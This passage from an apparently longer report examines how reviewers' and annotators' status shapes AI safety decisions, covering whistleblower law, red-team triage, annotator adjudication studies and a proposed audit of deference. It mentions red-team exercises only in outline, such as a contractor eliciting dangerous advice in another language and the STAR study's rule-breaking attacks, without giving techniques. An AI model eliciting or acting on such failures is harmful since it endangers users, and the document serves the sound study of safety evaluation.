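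The protection covers only employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their report must concern either a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A report of a failed test in one language might well not qualify.

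The act protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to investigate. A researcher who confides in an outside evaluator such as METR would need to rely on other laws or on the company's permission. Companies that invite evaluators in could fix this by promising in writing that staff may answer any question within the evaluator's scope.

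Legal protection helps mainly by making it less risky to voice a concern. It can't make a chair take the concern seriously, and it doesn't help a junior member who stays quiet because they assume the expert knows better. Even when a retaliation claim succeeds, it usually does so long after the model's release. A dissenter may also doubt that winning in court would repair their reputation in such a small industry.

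## Red-team triage and annotator adjudication

Many concerns about an AI system never reach a review board. A tester reports a failure or an annotator marks an answer as unsafe, and someone else decides what to do about it. Testers and annotators often work alone, so no colleague can talk over them. But the person deciding often has higher standing and may know who raised the concern, so expertise cues can still influence the decision.

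### From a red-team finding to a fix

Suppose the failed test in the release-panel example began as a red-team report. A contractor who speaks the language got the model to give dangerous advice in it. The finding then has to get through several stages:

1. The company recruits testers and tells them what to look for.
2. The contractor finds the failure and writes it up.
3. Someone tries to reproduce it.
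4. A triage lead rates its severity.
5. The people responsible for the model fix the problem, accept the risk or put off the decision.

Credentials have a proper role in recruiting testers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a red team's composition and instructions can significantly influence which risks it covers, and finding no problem doesn't mean the risk is low. If only one tester reports a problem in a particular language, that may be because no one else on the team speaks it.

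Credentials can do more harm once the contractor has reported the failure. Ren and colleagues list the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers among the problems they found in their interviews. They also cite earlier research in which companies treated AI ethics work as a low-status chore and often gave it to women or other under-represented staff. Some red-team findings may therefore come from people whose colleagues already expect little of them.

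The finder's reputation could even affect how many times a triage lead tries to reproduce a failure. A model's answers vary, so a real failure may not recur on the first try. If it occurs in 10% of attempts, someone who tries five times has a 59% chance of never seeing it, and would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A triage lead might give up on a contractor's report after five attempts but keep trying for a well-known researcher. The researcher's findings would then seem more reliable than the contractor's, even if they weren't. Setting the same number of attempts for every report would prevent this.

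Severity ratings leave more room for judgement. One common method is to score a failure's seriousness and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. A lead who trusts the contractor might give a failure the contractor found 4 on each, for a rating of 16, while a lead with doubts might give it 3 on each, for a rating of 9. The doubt lowers both scores because people don't separate the two questions well. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated AI answers about mental health, and the ratings for severity and likelihood of harm had a correlation of 0.91.

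At the final stage, a well-connected finder can keep asking why nobody has fixed the problem. A contractor whose assignment has ended can't.

Credentials could matter at these points, but this isn't evidence that they do. Ren and colleagues interviewed practitioners but didn't compare how companies treated the same finding from different people, and Feffer and colleagues' experiments tested the wording of instructions. The closest experimental evidence is the UAI trial, in which decisions followed senior reviewers less often when reviewers couldn't see each other's names. A company could test this directly by sending the same report to different triage leads and varying the submitter's job title.

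Hiding names should do less harm in triage than in a discussion, because a red-team report usually includes a transcript that others can check. The lead could rate the failure from the transcript and learn the finder's name only if questions came up. Some transcripts need a specialist. To judge whether a recipe for a toxin would work, for instance, the lead should ask a chemist instead of relying on the finder's title.

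### Arbitration among equals

A red team can also use expertise to decide who judges a finding without giving anyone a higher rank, as *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes. In January 2024, 225 people attacked a Google model in 8,360 conversations. Each person received automatically generated instructions specifying which safety rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try and, for some rules, which demographic group to target.

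Two annotators then rated each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and wrote down their reasons. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations and fact-checkers rated those about public affairs. For hate speech and stereotypes, the annotators normally belonged to the group under attack, because Weidinger and colleagues count lived experience as a form of expertise.

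If the two ratings differed by at least two points, a third person, the arbitrator, read the conversation and both sets of reasons, then added a rating and an explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings. Arbitrators had to meet the same matching requirements as annotators, and participants could do more than one of the jobs, so the arbitrator's authority came from seeing more arguments rather than from seniority.

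The two-point rule misses some important disagreements. If ratings of 1 and 2 mean that the model kept the rule it was given, and 3 and 4 mean that it broke it, annotators who choose 2 and 3 disagree about whether the model broke the rule but don't trigger arbitration. A safety team could call in an arbitrator whenever two ratings fall on opposite sides of the middle. It could also ask the arbitrator to rate the conversation before reading anyone's reasons, to see how much those reasons change the arbitrator's mind.

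Weidinger and colleagues compared annotators from inside and outside the targeted group, but they did not compare arbitrators who knew who had written each reason with arbitrators who didn't. STAR is therefore a useful model for a procedure, but it does not test the effect of status cues.

### Who gives the final label

In other recent datasets, a senior person settles disagreements between annotators. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, collected about 200,000 Bangla comments on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Fourteen undergraduates labelled the comments positive, neutral or negative, with two working independently on each. When they disagreed, one of ten senior validators reviewed the comment. The labels concern sentiment, not safety, but many comments were sarcastic or alluded to politics, and the less obvious reading of such a comment may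 be the right one.

The undergraduates' chance-corrected agreement was 0.73. Given the final mix of labels, this implies that they disagreed on roughly 17% of comments, so the seniors must have settled about 34,000 conflicts. In a blind audit, 94.2% of the auditors' labels matched the final ones. That is a good result for the whole dataset, but the seniors' decisions may have been less accurate. If the audited sample was typical and all the mismatches fell on disputed comments, the auditors rejected around a third of the seniors' labels. An audit of only the disputed comments would show how well the seniors did.

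Of the items that Hazra and colleagues checked for *SAFETUTORS*, 91.3% had consistent final labels after discussion and a senior researcher's rulings. Good rulings and deference would both make the labels consistent, so we can't tell from this figure which one occurred.

A simple safeguard is to store the final label separately from the original ones, so that anyone with the records can see which annotators were overruled. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) did this in *AURA-Eval* when they checked AI judges' ratings of how AI agents handle risky tasks. Three people independently labelled each item, and reviewers then settled the unresolved cases without altering anyone's original label. Of the 243 items retained, the annotators were unanimous on 165, split two to one on 67 and gave three different labels on 11.

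Shang and colleagues also dropped eight items, four because the scenario was unclear and four because more than one label was defensible. Dropping such items makes sense for a test that needs right answers, but a company that did this with safety cases would discard some of the cases it most needs to discuss.

In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose to leave expert disagreements unresolved. Two oncologists independently reviewed 50 invented lung-cancer cases and judged whether the recommended treatment in each was supported, partially supported, unsupported or impossible to assess from the information given. They agreed on 34 cases, a moderate level of agreement after allowing for chance (0.55). The researchers had deliberately included many difficult cases, so ordinary ones would probably produce more agreement.

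In seven of the 16 disagreements, one oncologist thought too much information was missing, while the other accepted the genetic evidence. Three were about whether an approved drug counts as supported when it may not be the best choice, and two were about whether a patient's poor general condition called for further review. If a senior doctor had simply settled each case, readers might never have seen these patterns.

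Even so, the disagreements don't affect how the benchmark scores AI systems. Each case has a single reference label, and one of the oncologists agreed with all 50 labels. An AI system that reasoned like the other oncologist would lose marks on 16 cases. Recording a disagreement is useful for research, but it protects a minority concern only if someone consults the record before making a decision.

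### When experts disagree on principle

Jafari and colleagues argue that adjudication can't settle some expert disagreements. In their study, three psychiatrists practised for 90 minutes with a shared scoring guide, then independently rated 360 AI answers on eight qualities, each on a five-point scale. The answers came from four models and concerned problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD.

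The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor. The lowest value was for "boundaries", or how clearly an answer set out the AI's limitations. Krippendorff's alpha, a second measure of agreement, was −0.20 for boundaries, which means the psychiatrists agreed less than they would have by chance.

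Interviews suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed. Psychiatrist C gave high marks for boundaries only if an answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few answers did, so C gave 92% of the answers a 2. Psychiatrist A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that A gave a 4. Averaging a 2 and a 4 produces a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's standard.

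In general, psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B asked whether the answer would encourage someone to seek help, and C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. The psychiatrists differed more about answers that might support suicidal thoughts (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about answers on ADHD (0.46).

Jafari and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that adjudication would help. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and more training might only teach them to conform. They understood the scoring guide but held different professional views, so to agree, one of them would have to give up a defensible position. And adjudication depends on there being a right answer to find, but there may not be one for a reply to someone in distress.

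The evidence that A and C applied different standards for boundaries is convincing because their ratings differed so regularly, but it is weaker for the other qualities. Only three psychiatrists took part, and each rated every answer once, so we don't know how consistently each would have rated the same answer again. Low reliability can also mean that the answers were similar in quality, and the average deviation was only around half a point.

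The paper also defines the harm scores inconsistently, first describing 5 as the best score on every quality but later treating higher scores as meaning more harm. C gave the highest harm scores, so C was the most lenient of the three about harm under the first definition and the strictest under the second. The researchers' description of C as consistently demanding fits only the second.

Even for boundaries, the argument allows some kinds of decision. Having a senior psychiatrist settle 360 disputes between A and C one at a time would be pointless, but a company could decide once, and openly, whether its model must remind users that it is an AI. A and C could then both apply the rule, and whichever disagreed with it could say so in a minority report.

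Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement over safety labels, each with its own remedy:

- Annotators may misunderstand the task or make a slip, which calls for training and quality checks.
- The rules may be unclear, for example about whether a model may quote offensive language for teaching. The company should then rewrite them.
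- Annotators may hold different values, so the company has to discuss whose views to include and how.

A majority vote treats all three alike. The causes can also overlap, because making a vague rule precise often means choosing between values.

Annotators' explanations may not reveal why they disagree, since people can't always report accurately how they reached a decision. Oesterling and colleagues therefore infer each annotator's rules from the labels alone. Their software records which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, appear in each text, then fits a simple formula that predicts when the annotator will call a text unsafe. Comparing two people's formulas might show that one objects to any mention of drugs and the other only to instructions for making them.

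The formulas predicted AI annotators' labels with over 80% accuracy, which is enough to help choose what to ask an annotator about, but not to determine why that person objected to a particular answer.

### When adjudication corrects mistakes

Adjudication works better when the records contain an answer. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) required reference answers to 500 questions about patients with a blood cancer. Some answers were in a single document, while others required doctors to combine evidence from several years. Two of four oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist reviewed the disagreements.

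The oncologists agreed directly on 326 questions. The researchers kept another 143 after adjudication and excluded 31. Most of the adjudicated disagreements were trivial, so part of an adjudicator's job is to recognise differences that don't matter. In 39% the two answers were interchangeable, and in another 36% the difference had no clinical importance. Only 12 disagreements were clinically significant.

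The finished reference answers still contained mistakes. An AI system later gave different answers to 115 of the questions, and the senior haematologist reviewed those too. In 11 cases the AI was right and the reference answer was wrong, and in 39 both were defensible. The haematologist had also settled the original disagreements, but a second doctor who independently reclassified 46 of the cases largely agreed with the review. The review covered only questions where the AI's answer differed from the reference answer, so it could not find mistakes that appeared in both.

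Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) used disagreement between annotators to improve both the labels and the labelling rules in *CRADLE BENCH*. Four mental health professionals labelled Reddit posts for signs of crises such as self-harm, rape and domestic violence. In the first three rounds, two people labelled each post independently and the team discussed their conflicts. During those rounds, the team added a category for child abuse, separated active from passive suicidal thoughts and began to record whether the danger was past or ongoing. The team would not have made these changes if it had only ruled on each post.

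Only one person labelled each post in later rounds, so disagreements between annotators could not reveal mistakes. The researchers instead compared the finished labels with the answers of two AI models. They sent 131 of the 600 test posts, on which the models differed from the human label, to a psychologist who could keep or change each label.

This is an easy way to catch slips, but it may bias the labels towards the AI models' opinions, because the psychologist never reviews a mistake that the models share. Mixing in some undisputed posts, without telling the psychologist which they were, would show how many such mistakes remained.

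### One objection among three annotators

Suppose a parent asks a model in Hindi how much medicine to give a child with a fever. The model gives the adult dose, but the machine translation leaves out the word "adult". Two annotators read the translation and label the answer safe. The third reads Hindi and labels it unsafe. The senior researcher who settles conflicts doesn't read Hindi either.

| Procedure | Final record | What happens to the objection |
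|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Safe | It disappears |
| Senior researcher decides | Safe | It disappears, unless the researcher has someone check the Hindi |
| Keep the distribution | Two safe, one unsafe | It survives if later users look at the split |
| Flag any objection | Safe for now, with the objection and its reason attached | Another Hindi reader checks the answer |

Procedures that preserve a lone annotator's objection also preserve many mistaken objections. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 50 are unsafe. Each of three annotators independently recognises 60% of the unsafe answers and wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones. A majority vote catches about 32 of the unsafe answers. Another 14 receive a single objection, and three receive none. But about 129 safe answers also receive a single objection, so the company would have to check 143 flagged answers to find 14 more unsafe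 ones.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed failure is. The odds that an answer with one objection is safe are about 9 to 1. A company that requires at least 10 to 1, as in the release-panel example, should reject the answer or check it again, even though two of the three annotators approved it.

On the same figures, when one of three annotators objects, the chance that the answer is unsafe is about one in ten rather than one in three, so the split between annotators is not itself a probability. If the company's software later reduces every split to the majority's label, it has brought back the majority vote.

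Some evidence suggests that splits are a useful warning. Shang and colleagues compared the verdicts of five AI judges with human labels for whether an agent's action was safe. When the judges were unanimous, their verdict matched the human label in 37 of 38 cases. When they were split, the majority matched it in only 29 of 46. Human annotators may behave differently, but a company with limited time would do well to check the split cases first.

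Jafari and colleagues also recommend treating disagreement as a reason for closer review. They suggest that experts state their approach before they begin, so the record shows which approach led to which rating. For the fever question, noting that the third annotator reads Hindi would be more useful than giving their job title.

### The lone-label audit

A company can measure whether its adjudicators judge the label or the person who gave it. The basic figure is the lone-label rate, which is how often the label of the one annotator who disagreed with two others becomes final:

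lone-label rate = split items on which the lone label became final / all split items

The company would compare this rate when adjudicators can see the annotators' names and titles and when they can't. An audit could work like this:

1. Three annotators label each item as safe or unsafe independently and write a short reason.
2. The company selects the items with a two-to-one split and groups them by whether the lone annotator is junior or senior.
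3. Within each group, a computer randomly chooses which items will show names and titles.
4. Each adjudicator receives some items of each type, with the labels and reasons in random order, and never sees the same item twice.
5. The company compares the lone-label rates.

A single overall rate isn't enough, because names may help senior annotators and hurt junior ones by similar amounts. A better measure of deference is:

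D = (Sₙ − Jₙ) − (Sₕ − Jₕ)

Here S and J are the lone-label rates for senior and junior annotators, n means that names are shown, and h means that they are hidden. If seniors write better reasons, their labels should win more often even when names are hidden. The formula subtracts that advantage, leaving the effect of knowing who the annotators are.

This still doesn't show whether the deference is a mistake. To find out, the company needs some items with known answers, such as failures that specialists have confirmed or test items written for the purpose. It can then count how often a lone label becomes the final label when it is right, and how often when it is wrong. The figures below are invented.

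| Lone annotator | Lone label wins, names hidden | Lone label wins, names shown |
|---|---|---|
| Junior and right | 60% | 45% |
| Junior and wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Senior and right | 60% | 75% |
| Senior and wrong | 20% | 40% |

Suppose the company has equal numbers of junior and senior lone labels, and 30% of each are right. When names are shown, the lone-label rate for juniors falls from 32% to about 21%, while the rate for seniors rises to about 51%, so D is 30 percentage points. This gap is easy to miss in the overall rate, which rises only from 32% to about 36%. Showing names also lowers the accuracy of the final labels from 74% to about 71%, because the adjudicators defer to seniors who are no more reliable than the juniors.

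If the seniors' lone labels were right 60% of the time, the same behaviour would raise accuracy slightly, from 71% to 73%. The deference would be just as strong, but the titles would carry useful information. The company might still prefer to hide the titles and give more weight to annotators who do well on tests, regardless of rank. It should also count missed unsafe answers separately, because a small gain in overall accuracy could hide an increase in the most serious mistakes.

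An audit with 75 split items in each of the four groups, 300 in all, would have about an 80% chance of detecting a 30-point effect. At the rate of two-to-one splits in *AURA-Eval*, the company would need to label about 1,100 items to get 300 splits. Detecting an effect half as large would require about four times as many items. If one senior researcher settles every conflict, the audit can measure only that person's habits. Adjudicators may also recognise a colleague's writing, so the company should ask them afterwards to guess who wrote each reason.

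Questions like the one that divided psychiatrists A and C may have no right answer against which to measure accuracy. The audit can still show whether adjudicators choose a label more often when they know a senior person gave it. If they do, the company may be adopting that person's values without having decided to.
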